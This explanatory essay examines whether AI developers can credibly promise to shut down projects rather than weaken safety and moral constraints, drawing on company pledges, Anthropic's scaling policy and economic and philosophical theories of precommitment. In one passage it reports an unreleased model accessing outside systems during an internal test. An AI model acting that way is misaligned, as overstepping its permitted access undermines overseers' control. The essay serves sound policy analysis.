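# Promising to Shut Down an AI Project Rather Than Weaken Its Constraints

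## What a promise to shut down is, and who has made one

Companies that build advanced AI set limits on their own work. A company may say that it will not release a model until the model has passed certain tests, or that it will not sell its models for certain uses. Such limits cost money, and a developer can reach a point where it can no longer afford to operate within them. A rival may have released something better and customers may be leaving, while the developer must keep paying for computing power even if its next model is not ready. The developer must then either weaken the limits or close the project. A developer that promises to shut down commits in advance to closing the project.

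A developer choosing between shutting down a project and weakening its constraints could face very heavy pressure to weaken them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, filed to sell its shares to the public in October 2026. The AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, counted roughly $800 billion in commitments to buy computing power, against $131 billion on hand. Anthropic took in more cash than it spent in the first half of the year, so it does not face that choice today. But it must keep selling for years to meet its commitments, and a long halt would put those payments in doubt.

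### Constraints, and the ways of stopping

A *constraint* is a limit on safety or moral grounds that a developer says it will not cross for commercial gain. In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders describes how OpenAI, where he worked as a researcher for three years, adopted a safety constraint. The company was drafting its Preparedness Framework, which grades how dangerous its models are. The first draft left open whether OpenAI would release a model graded "Critical", the worst grade. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether staff couldn't imagine wanting to release one. Saunders and several others argued for a firm limit, and OpenAI agreed not to release a model graded High or Critical unless it could first reduce the risk.

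Moral constraints rule out a use or an act no matter what would be gained. Anthropic refused to let the US government use its models for any lawful purpose, a phrase broad enough to cover mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In response, President Trump said in February 2026 that he had directed all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*), and the Department of War designated Anthropic a national security risk. The company is fighting the designation in court.

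A developer can meet a safety constraint by spending money on more testing, more time and better safeguards. Spending can't resolve a moral constraint, because the objection isn't to how well the system works. Anthropic's refusal to supply a surveillance system, for example, would apply even if the system worked perfectly. A developer in financial trouble would therefore probably weaken its safety constraints gradually, by shortening a test or raising a threshold, but give up a moral constraint all at once, by signing a single contract.

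Some loosening is reasonable. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), wrote of "relaxing constraints with more evidence". He recalled how nervous the company had been about publishing the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of GPT-2, an early language model, and called that worry misplaced. A developer that drops a limit because the danger has turned out to be small has not betrayed anyone's trust. The promise to shut down is aimed at a developer that has learned only that the limit is expensive. Outsiders may struggle to tell these cases apart, and a company short of money has an obvious reason to claim that the evidence has changed.

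People also confuse three different promises: to delay a release, to halt development, and to shut down the project. Delaying a release is the mildest. The developer loses sales, but its staff may go on using the model inside the company, perhaps to help build the next one. Halting development is a bigger sacrifice because it also delays the next model. Both are forms of *pause*, a halt to training or release that the developer means to end once some condition is met.

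Anthropic has tried pausing development on a small scale. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the company had delayed the first and largest stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks. The delay was mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how closely its behavior matches what its makers intend. Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule that, after training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research on making later models more capable.

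*Decommissioning* means ending a project for good, which requires deciding what happens to its models, staff and assets. A six-week delay doesn't require those decisions. A developer that closes could delete its weights, lock them away, give them to a government or sell them. If it sold them to a company with looser limits, it would technically keep its promise but defeat the purpose. A similar problem arises if its researchers or chips go to such a company. Saunders doubts that a leading laboratory would ever close entirely. He thinks one could realistically stop making its models more capable and work instead on products and reliability, which would end one line of research but keep the business running.

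Any promise to stop is an attempt at a *commitment device*, an arrangement made now that removes a later option or makes it harder to choose. A bare statement of intent barely qualifies. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes a stronger device the company once had, a cap on what shareholders could earn, meant to keep the hope of unlimited profit from tempting the company into deploying something catastrophic.

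The most common form among AI developers is the *if-then commitment*, a promise that if a model has a given capability, the developer will either have given safeguards in place or stop work. The rule Saunders and his colleagues won is close to this form, as is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its published policy for managing catastrophic risk. The condition that activates the promise is its *trigger*, which at OpenAI was a grade of High or Critical. Someone has to decide whether the trigger has occurred and whether the safeguards are good enough. Saunders was uneasy that OpenAI let its chief executive make the final decision on safeguards, even against the advice of its safety advisers. A *firewall* is a set of ownership or governance rules that keep those who profit from a project from deciding whether it continues. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an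 example, a trust of "financially disinterested trustees" with the power to elect most of the company's directors.

### What developers have actually promised

OpenAI made its promise early, in its 2018 Charter. The company worried that the last stage of work on artificial general intelligence (AGI) might become a race with no time for precautions. It defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger. The promise rests on an earlier line in the Charter, where OpenAI says it will also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helps others build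 AGI that benefits everyone. OpenAI could therefore stop its own project and still fulfill its mission.

This would be an odd sort of shutdown, though, because OpenAI's staff would go on helping to build AGI for another developer. The trigger is a rival's progress, so a developer that was running out of money would not have to stop if no trustworthy rival was near the goal. OpenAI would also have to decide that a competitor was both well-intentioned and close to building AGI, which companies do not easily conclude about their rivals. Saunders thought the clause mostly unrealistic.

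It is a little unclear whether the clause still stands, because OpenAI seems to have neither withdrawn it nor repeated it. The Charter was on OpenAI's website in late June 2026 with the clause intact, but the principles that Altman published that April do not include it. In the nearest passage, OpenAI expects that it will at times need to work with governments and other AGI projects to solve serious problems "before proceeding further with our work". Under the last of the five principles, "Adaptability", OpenAI may revise the others but promises to be open about when and why.

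Sixteen companies made a different promise in May 2024, at an international summit in Seoul. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai. Each agreed to set thresholds in advance, beyond which a model's risks would be intolerable unless reduced. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, in which the companies "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep the risk below the thresholds. The UK government, announcing the agreement, said this would apply in "the most extreme circumstances".

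This is a real if-then commitment, but it covers one model at a time, so a company could abandon one model and start another the next day without breaking its word. The companies also choose their own thresholds, taking advice from governments "as appropriate", and they may change their approach as the science develops, provided they explain themselves in public. A developer in financial trouble can therefore raise its threshold instead of crossing it.

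The Seoul text also has an *escape clause*, a stated circumstance in which a promise ceases to bind. The companies promise to tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments, except where doing so would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. The text has no stated *penalty*, which is whatever a developer loses by breaking its promise, in money, law, staff or reputation. The commitments are voluntary, and a company that broke them would risk embarrassment and perhaps some resignations. AI companies can write much stiffer terms when they choose to. Saunders says that OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing employees with the loss of vested shares worth millions of dollars if they said anything negative about the company, an arrangement it later took steps to undo.

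Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, has been blunter about stopping. In November 2025 he announced a team to work on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human performance. Suleyman (2025), in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, wrote that Microsoft was not building it "at any cost, with no limits", and that people should reject any technology that fails to advance human civilisation. A month later he made something closer to a pledge. According to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025), he said that Microsoft would not continue to develop a system that "has the potential to run away from us", and called this "kind of a novel position in the industry". The News International's *Microsoft executives draw a red line* (2026) quotes him as still saying a year later that "if we can’t align it we should not build it".

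Taken literally, that 2025 pledge is easily triggered. Suleyman had written only weeks earlier that nobody he had met, in any company or field, had a reassuring answer to how one guarantees that a superintelligence is safe. If that is so, any superintelligence could run away, and under the pledge Microsoft should not build one. He proposes instead to build something narrower, with limited autonomy and aimed at particular fields such as medicine. That may be a good plan, but it means the pledge steers Microsoft's research and does not threaten to end it. He also asked in the essay who would judge whether people were losing control, and did not answer.

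The promise with the widest reach is half a sentence in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay on slowing AI down that Anthropic's chief executive published on 30 November 2026 (Amodei, 2026). Amodei called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes AI can be built safely, and added in brackets, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Since Anthropic does little besides build AI, this presumably means the whole company would stop. He gave no test for the change of belief and no plan for the models or the staff. The people who would have to change their minds are also among those who would lose most if the company stopped.

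The belief is also hard to dislodge, because it is only about what is possible. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. Amodei evidently holds the belief alongside that estimate, and he could become much more pessimistic before he had to stop anything under his own condition.

None of these four is a promise to close permanently. Under its clause, OpenAI would put its effort behind another project, the Seoul signatories and Suleyman spoke of a model or a system, and Amodei did not say how long "stop" would last. Economic pressure doesn't trigger any of the promises either. A developer might still think it could make its next model safe, but be unable to pay for the extra year of work while rivals pressed ahead. It could then raise its thresholds, publish its reasons and carry on, and could fairly argue that it had kept all four promises.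 The promises also don't cover moral constraints. If the same developer came under pressure to sell surveillance tools it had sworn off, none of the four would require it to close instead.

AI companies have recently offered to slow down. Sam Altman told the UN Security Council in September 2026 that OpenAI would do so (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*). Two months later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, he and his colleagues favoured limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but also called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI". Mowshowitz concluded from Anthropic's share filing that the company would unilaterally let in outside evaluators but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did too.

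A developer could still make the stronger promise, but it is unclear whether it would keep it. The record on smaller sacrifices is mixed. Amodei says that Anthropic has many times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't. Closing would be a far larger sacrifice than anything either of them has in mind.

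If Amodei and Saunders are right, a developer could keep its promise to shut down, at enormous expense, and leave the world no safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that not building AI deprives humanity of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers. Saunders, who resigned from OpenAI over its leadership and decisions, fears the race far more than falling behind in it, but he also thinks that shutting a laboratory down would not help.

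## Why a developer would bind itself in advance

A developer that trusted itself to close when closing was right would have no need to promise anything. It could wait and decide at the time, when it would know more. The case for promising therefore starts from distrust, and it has five premises:

1. At some point, closing the project would be better than weakening its constraints.
2. When that point comes, the developer will prefer to weaken them, though it has learned nothing new about the danger.
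3. Its earlier judgment is the better one.
4. It can do something now that will make it close then.
5. Doing so is worth the loss of freedom to choose later.

Many people who reject the first premise rely on the *replaceability argument*, the claim that refusing to do something harmful achieves nothing if someone else will do it anyway. The other premises are about the developer itself.

### Preferences that reverse

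Economists call the reversal in the second premise *time inconsistency*, which means preferring one course in advance and another when it is time to act, without having learned anything relevant in between. Strotz (1956), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, showed that this can happen even to someone who predicts the future perfectly. He imagined a person who plans how to use up a fixed stock of goods and cares less about a pleasure the further off it is. Strotz proved that this person will stick to the plan only if each extra year of delay reduces the value of a pleasure by the same proportion. Otherwise, the person will generally abandon the plan even if everything turns out as expected.

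Suppose that weakening a constraint would bring a developer an immediate gain of 60 and cause harm of 100 a year later. The developer counts today's outcomes in full, those a year away at 50%, and those two years away at 45%. A year before the decision, the gain counts for 30 and the harm for 45, so the developer plans to shut the project down instead. On the day, the gain counts for 60 and the harm for 50, so it weakens the constraint, even though the gain and harm themselves haven't changed. If each year of delay had instead reduced the value by a tenth, the gain would have counted for 54 and the harm for 81 a year before, and 60 and 90 on the day, so the developer would have shut the project down as planned.

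Strotz thought that people who foresee this can respond in two ways. They can precommit, by removing the later option or "contriving a penalty" for taking it, or they can choose only plans they will actually follow. For an AI developer, the second response might mean never starting a project that it should be prepared to shut down if it knows it wouldn't do so.

Not every change of mind calls for precommitment. Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, pointed out that people normally want their later preferences to govern. For example, someone who expects to want a film in the evening books a hotel room with a television. Schelling was interested in the guest who expects to want the film and would pay extra to have the television disconnected. His *Self-command in practice, in policy, and in a theory of rational choice* lists other tactics, such as letting a friend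 hold your car keys, ordering lunch in advance and submitting to surveillance. Companies can do much the same by giving an outside body the final decision, signing contracts or letting in inspectors.

### Which judgment to trust

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering toward them, and tells the crew to ignore him if he begs for release. Pelc (2026), in *Ulysses Unbound*, asks his students how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. The same question applies to AI developers, because the executives who want to carry on in a crisis will know more about the company and its models than the people who wrote the promise years before.

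Knowing more about the stakes doesn't settle whose decision should stand, though. Schelling recalled a scene from an early film of *Moby Dick* in which Captain Ahab, who has just lost a leg, begs his sailors not to let the blacksmith burn the wound closed. Ahab understands the medical stakes better than any viewer, and he speaks clearly. The sailors hold him down anyway, and Schelling assumed nobody would blame them. But Schelling also admitted he was biased, because he wrote only when he was awake and the self that would rather stay in bed never got to argue its case. People who draft safety policies early in a project have a similar bias, because no customer yet depends on the product and no employee's savings are tied up in it.

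Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, distinguishes cases where it is rational to bind oneself in advance from cases where it isn't. An office worker, whom he calls Ulysses, decides before he passes his favorite bar to go home to dinner. Deciding early is rational because he has reason to distrust the judgment he will make when his friends call from the door. Mark, an 11-year-old, finds girls repellent but can see from older boys that he will change his mind. He shouldn't swear off girls for life, because he has no reason to think that his older self will judge badly. By the same reasoning, a developer has grounds to bind itself against a change of mind caused by being unable to meet payroll, but not against one that comes from understanding its models better.

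Strotz would trust people to divide their money between future dates as long as none of those dates was close. By that standard, a developer should write its stopping conditions well before it expects to need them. Saunders also wants developers to write down such conditions, along with a plan for stopping. He distrusts the later judgment of people with great wealth or power at stake. He also distrusts the later judgment of those who have worked hardest on making a system safe, because he thinks they struggle to keep its dangers in mind.

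A company's preferences can reverse even if nobody in it changes their mind. Saunders says that many, perhaps all, of the people at OpenAI who spoke up against releasing models graded "Critical" for risk later left. If cautious staff leave and others replace them, the company will come to prefer continuing the project to shutting it down.

A promise by a company's founders mostly binds other people. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* to his second book on self-binding, Elster (2000) wrote that he had once seen political constitutions as devices by which a people binds itself, but had come to think it nearer the truth that people in politics bind others. He noted that Ulysses, besides having himself tied to the mast, put wax in his rowers' ears. Later executives and investors could complain that they never agreed to a shutdown. The founders can answer that these people knew the rule when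 they joined, but only if it was public and clear at the time.

### What investors and customers expect

The argument so far depends on some failing in the developer's later judgment. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) found a reason for binding rules that applies even when later judgment is sound. In one of their examples, a government would prefer that nobody built houses on a flood plain. If people were sure it would never pay for dams and levees, they would stay away. But they know that once the houses are there, protecting them will be worth the cost, so they build, and the government builds the levees. The government makes the best choice available at every step and still ends up worse off than if it had been unable to build them.

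If people expect a developer to weaken its constraints rather than shut down, investors will fund it as though the constraints didn't exist, customers will build their businesses on its models, and employees will take much of their pay in shares. Shutting down in a crisis would then hurt all of them badly, which would give the developer a decent reason to carry on. If they had believed a promise to shut down, some would have invested less, kept a second supplier or asked for more of their pay in cash. A promise that people believe therefore reduces the pressure to break it. It also makes raising money harder, so the developer might reach the crisis sooner.

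Kydland and Prescott wanted economic rules to be simple enough that everybody would notice a departure, and slow to change except in an emergency. They suggested that new rules might take effect only after two years. A developer could delay changes to its constraints in the same way, but if it were about to run out of money, it would surely call that an emergency to avoid the delay.

### How the pressure builds

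Closing a project usually gets more expensive as it goes on, even for a developer that ignores what it has already spent. Suppose a model will cost 100 to build and bring in 120. Before work starts, giving it up means forgoing a profit of 20. After the developer has spent 90, it needs to spend only another 10 to collect the 120, so giving it up means forgoing 110. That reasoning is sound, but people also continue failing projects for a mistaken reason, which is that they have already put so much into them. Psychologists have studied this tendency in experiments on escalation.

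Closing also becomes harder over time for other reasons. The developer hires people who would lose their jobs if it closed, and commits to buying computing power years ahead, as Anthropic has done on a vast scale. Investors who bought shares at a high price need it to keep growing. Some customers come to depend on its models for important work, so closing would harm people who did nothing wrong. A rival's success reduces the developer's income and makes its next release more urgent.

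The pressure to weaken constraints doesn't always rise. A developer with large reserves can afford a long halt, and one with no prospects gives up little by closing. The pressure is probably worst for a developer that is short of cash but has a valuable model almost ready.

Few developers would abandon a constraint all at once under this pressure if they could do it gradually. Bénabou and Tirole (2004), in *Willpower and Personal Rules*, modeled how small lapses lead to larger ones. In their theory, people remember what they did better than why they did it, so they treat their past behavior as evidence of their willpower. Someone who breaks a diet once concludes that they are the sort of person who breaks diets, and has less reason to hold out next time. Personal rules work because people fear setting that precedent.

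The theory is about individuals, but companies forget reasons even more easily, because staff leave. A new employee who learns that the company once released a model after a shortened test, but not that there was a good reason, will assume that the company's tests are negotiable. Bénabou and Tirole found that people can restrain themselves better with "bright line" rules, which make any lapse obvious. They also warned that such rules can go too far. A person who has little confidence and can't easily check past excuses may treat every trivial choice as a test of will and end up a miser or a workaholic. Similarly, a developer might keep a useless safety test for years for fear that dropping it would look weak.

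### A model of the decision

A small model brings these pieces together. Let *G* be the gain from weakening the constraint and carrying on instead of closing, and *H* the expected harm from doing so. Let *w* be the weight the developer gives to that harm, where 1 means that it counts the harm in full. Let *P* be the penalty for breaking the promise. The developer weakens its constraint if

G > wH + P.

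With G at 60 and H at 100, a developer that counts the harm in full shuts the project down even if there is no penalty for continuing, because 60 is less than 100. If pressure reduces w to 0.5, the harm counts for only 50, and the developer weakens the constraint unless P is at least 10. In the discounting example, w fell from 0.9 a year beforehand to 0.5 on the day.

If the gain and the harm both grow tenfold, the developer compares 600 with 500 plus the penalty P, so P must be at least 100. The old penalty of 10 is now too small to change the decision. A fixed fine or bad publicity might hold a small company to its promise but be trivial to the same company once it is worth ten times as much.

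A bigger penalty is not always better, because the developer may have overestimated the danger. If H was really 40, closing gives up 60 to avoid harm of 40, a net loss of 20. Suppose the developer learns this before it has to decide, but still counts only half the harm. It will carry on, as it should, unless P is 40 or more.

| Gain (G) | Harm (H) | Weight (w) | Smallest penalty that makes it close | Is closing right? |
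|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100 | 1 | None | Yes |
| 60 | 100 | 0.5 | 10 | Yes |
| 60 | 40 | 0.5 | 40 | No |
| 600 | 1,000 | 0.5 | 100 | Yes |
| 600 | 400 | 0.5 | 400 | No |

At the smaller scale, any penalty from 10 up to just under 40 leads to the right decision whether the harm is 100 or 40. At the larger scale, the penalty has to be at least 100 and below 400. No single figure works at both scales, so the penalty would have to grow with the project, perhaps as a share of the company's value.

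Small concessions can also defeat a penalty large enough to prevent outright abandonment. Suppose P is 15 and w is 0.5, so the developer won't abandon the constraint all at once (60 is less than 65). It could instead weaken the constraint in ten steps, each bringing a gain of 6 and harm of 10. If every step is too small for anyone to call it a breach, the developer pays no penalty and each time weighs a gain of 6 against harm it counts as 5. It therefore takes all ten steps and ends up abandoning the constraint anyway.

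The model leaves out a lot. It treats the penalty as certain, but a developer with an even chance of escaping it would need to face one twice as large for the same effect. It allows only two choices, although real developers can also pause, narrow or sell the project. It assumes that closing prevents all of H, which is false if rivals would cause some of the harm anyway. The developer also makes its own estimate of H, and a conveniently low estimate has the same effect as a low w.

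It also leaves out the value of waiting. Strotz thought people bind themselves so rarely because they are unsure what they will want and what chances will come up, and will give something up to keep their options open. A developer that closes for good loses the chance to find out that the harm was only 40. But carrying on could also destroy options if the harm is an irreversible catastrophe.

### Whether a developer can sincerely intend to close

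A promise to shut down may benefit a developer long before any crisis. Researchers might join because of it, and governments might trust the company more. The developer keeps those benefits whether or not it shuts down, so they give it no reason to keep the promise when the time comes. It is therefore unclear whether the developer can honestly intend today to do something it expects to have good reason to avoid.

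Kavka (1983) illustrated the difficulty in *The Toxin Puzzle*. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin will make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting damage. A brain scanner will check your intention, and if you have it, the money will be in your account by ten in the morning, hours before you are due to drink. You keep the money whether or not you drink. But you know that once it has arrived, you will have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. Kavka concluded that you can't form the intention just because you would be paid for it, since what people can intend depends on their reasons for doing the thing itself. According to *So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?*, most philosophers agree that ordinary people couldn't win the money simply by deciding to drink.

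A developer that promises to close only because the promise attracts staff and goodwill is in the same position. It can't sincerely make the promise if it foresees that it won't keep it. The puzzle is less of a problem for a developer that makes the promise because it thinks closing would be right. When the time comes, the harm that closing would prevent will still give that developer a reason to close, even if it then gives the harm too little weight.

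Kavka's rules also exclude an obvious solution that any company could use. One character suggests signing a legal agreement to give everything you own, including the million, to your least favorite political party if you don't drink. You would then have a strong reason to drink, and could easily intend to. This penalty includes the prize, so it grows with the stakes, unlike the fixed penalty in the model. Experimenters have tried gentler contracts, under which people stake their own money on quitting smoking.

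Some philosophers, the best-known being Gauthier (1994) in *Assure and Threaten*, think you could rationally drink the toxin even without a penalty. On this view, as Macintosh (2022) describes it, you should deliberate in whatever way makes your life go best as a whole, and never act on an intention if that would leave you worse off than if you had never formed it. A million dollars and a day of illness is much better than neither, so you should intend to drink and then drink. Mele (1996), in *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle*, criticizes this view and a related one by Edward McClennen.

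Even if Gauthier is right, his view may not support keeping the promise when the stakes are highest. The developer with w at 0.5 would lose 10 by closing, by its own reckoning. Suppose the promise has brought it 15 in trust and recruits. It is better off having promised and closed than never having promised, so on Gauthier's view it should close. If the stakes grow tenfold and the benefits of the promise don't, the developer would reckon its loss from closing at 100, and keeping the promise would leave it worse off than never having made it. Gauthier's view would then no longer support closing, and if the developer foresaw this, it couldn't rationally have intended to close.

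Michael Bratman, whose work on planning Verbeek builds on, took a middle position. Alberts explains in *Bratman on Intending* that Bratman rejected the view that people should always follow their original plan, because it leaves them no room to reconsider, and the view that they should always do what looks best at the time, because it can't explain why anyone should resist temptation. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, his own test is whether at the end you would be glad to have kept to the plan and would regret having dropped it. A dieter would pass this test, but someone who drank the toxin would presumably feel ill and wish they hadn't, so the test doesn't support drinking it.

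The test is hard to apply to a developer that has closed, because whether it should be glad depends on whether the harm would have happened. It may never find that out, while its losses will be obvious. Verbeek's own view is more useful here. It holds that a settled plan rules out the alternatives unless new information arrives, so a developer that has learned only that its constraint is expensive has no grounds to reconsider. But Verbeek grants that people can break such plans. If the developer did so, outsiders who want the project to close could at most call it irrational.

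### Constraints that no gain outweighs

All of this treats the constraint as something to weigh, but many people would say that some constraints shouldn't be weighed. Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), distinguished goals from *side constraints*, which limit what a person may do in pursuit of any goal. Someone who accepts rights as side constraints could not violate one person's rights to prevent five similar violations, whereas someone whose goal was to minimize rights violations could.

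A developer that treats its refusal to build mass surveillance systems as a side constraint must refuse the contract however large G is compared with wH. It has no separate duty to close, but it will close if it can't survive without the money. Believing that it ought to refuse doesn't guarantee that it will, so the developer may still want a commitment device.

Nozick left open whether side constraints hold even when keeping them would lead to a moral catastrophe. According to *threshold deontology*, they don't. On this view, you may not kill an innocent person to save two others, or perhaps even a hundred, but you may if it would save enough people. Most of us probably find this more believable than an absolute ban.

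But a constraint with a threshold has the same weakness as a promise with a fixed penalty. If the threshold is 500 units of good, a developer will refuse to cross the line to achieve 60 but will cross it to achieve 600. The objection to promises was that developers drop them when the stakes rise, and threshold deontology permits developers to drop constraints once the stakes are high enough. A developer building the most powerful technology of its time will easily believe that they are.

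Defenders of thresholds can correctly reply that only averted disasters count toward the threshold, not a company's revenue. But this helps less than it should, because AI companies rarely describe the stakes as revenue. Someone who shares Amodei's view of what the world would lose by not building AI could honestly say that the company's survival would avert disaster, and so count it toward the threshold.

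A threshold could instead be a ratio. Saunders thinks that benefits of 1.1 times the harms don't justify imposing a serious risk on others, and that ten times might, if the developer is confident that its estimates aren't off by a factor of ten. A gain of 60 against harm of 100 fails this test, and so does 600 against 1,000. A ratio therefore still works as the stakes rise, unlike a fixed threshold. It still depends on honest estimates, and Saunders wants independent parties to review them.

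Absolutists refuse to set any threshold. They hold that people are responsible for what they do in a way that they aren't for everything they fail to prevent, and that a developer can always avoid the forbidden act by shutting down. Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Modern Moral Philosophy* (1958), warned against inventing extreme cases in which one would agree to do wrong. She thought the habit made people more willing to do wrong in ordinary cases. She would presumably have disliked the OpenAI executive's question about releasing a "Critical" model.

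Absolutists have to accept that a developer should refuse even if refusing let a catastrophe happen. They also have trouble with risk, because every release of a powerful model has some chance of causing serious harm, and an absolute ban on taking such chances would forbid releasing anything. If the ban allows small risks, somebody has to set the threshold that an absolute ban was meant to avoid. A constraint against a specific act, such as supplying a surveillance system, is therefore much better suited to being absolute than a safety constraint is.

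## Deciding when the promise applies

A penalty won't deter a developer that can deny its promise has come into force. To write a usable trigger, the developer must decide what to measure, who will judge the result, which result activates the promise, and what it must do next. AI companies have the most experience with *capability thresholds*, which are levels of ability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research is a good test case because the company revised it twice in 2026 and then announced that the threshold had been met.

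### From measurement to consequence

Anthropic fears that models could improve their successors at a runaway pace. No test measures that directly, so the company looks at how fast AI is progressing. Under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in February 2026, a model would cross the threshold if it could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one.

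By July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was at version 3.4, which gives two ways to meet the threshold. The first is met if a set of models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is met if Anthropic can "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress, provided that automation plausibly explains much of the doubling and the trend seems likely to lead to even faster progress. For example, if computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, for a ninefold gain overall, doubling the pace would mean an 81-fold gain in a year. If AI tools made research far faster but other things slowed it down, so that the overall pace held steady, Anthropic would not count the threshold as met. It concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

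The measurements are rough. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, spent almost three months examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, METR's main analysis found that scores on a broad index of capability were rising at about 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a margin of error from 1.5 to 2.8. Other assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fitted the data about equally well. Because the threshold is 2, we can't tell from these figures whether Anthropic had crossed it. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, also warn that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure.

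A developer could instead let an incident trigger the promise. In August 2026 OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training, after an unreleased model accessed outside systems during an internal test, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). People can recognize an incident more easily than a doubling. But an incident trigger works only after something has gone wrong, so it would come too late if the first serious incident were a catastrophe.

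At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, make the final decision about risk. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that elects most of the board, hear about it afterward. They have to approve it only if it depends heavily on the argument that rivals' models pose similar dangers anyway. Saunders objected to much the same arrangement at OpenAI.

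In August 2026 Anthropic publicly reported that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of 2. According to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), METR saw the private version of the report and calculated from one of its indicators that the factor was 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations leaned toward thinking the models had not.

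On November 10, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the direction of the company's research. Counting expectations is sensible, because by the time a faster pace shows up in test scores, the research behind it has already happened. But outsiders can't check an expectation, and Anthropic hasn't said which future models it has in mind.

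Once the threshold is met, Anthropic has to pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for problems, test its models' alignment, and report on all this, with outside review, but it doesn't have to stop anything. The first version of the policy was much stricter. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* summarizes it as a commitment to pause if Anthropic couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. The company gave up that promise in February 2026, arguing that if it paused alone, the least careful developers could set the pace. After its November announcement, it said it was still "evaluating the implications". A developer that had promised to close would need to name the day training ends, because otherwise it could delay closing for as long as it had money by continuing to evaluate the implications.

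### A trigger for economic pressure

Capability thresholds are based on danger, but a promise to close rather than weaken constraints needs to be triggered when the developer loosens a constraint because of the cost. The natural thing to monitor is the constraint itself. A cash balance would be easy to measure, but a developer can be careful or careless however much money it has.

Outsiders can track changes to Anthropic's policy fairly easily because the company publishes each version with a list of changes. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full assessments of its models from three months to six. It also dropped a rule that tests must leave a sixfold safety margin, and it replaced tests specified in advance with a general duty to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold. Each change gave the company more freedom, though each also had a respectable reason. The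 three-month schedule, for example, had pushed teams to run tests often instead of running them well.

If any loosening of constraints triggered the promise, Anthropic would have had to shut down in 2024 over changes that may have improved its testing. But if a developer can avoid shutting down by giving a reason, it will always have one. A workable promise would probably treat a loosened constraint as a breach unless the developer convinces someone outside the company that new evidence justifies the change. That person would also need to monitor what the developer does, since it can cut a test short without changing its written policy.

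### The grey zone

Even an honest judge may be unable to say whether a model is too dangerous. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of responsible scaling policies in 2023 and later led the work on version 3.0 at Anthropic, describes a "grey zone" in which a developer can no longer make a good case that the risk is low but can't make a convincing case that it is high. He once imagined a single line that companies would cross early enough to prevent serious danger but late enough for the evidence to persuade governments to act. He now expects a long stretch between those two points.

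Anthropic has been in that position. In May 2025 it turned on stronger protections against people using its models to make weapons, because it could no longer make a strong enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after much work, including a large randomized trial, Karnofsky said the company still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high.

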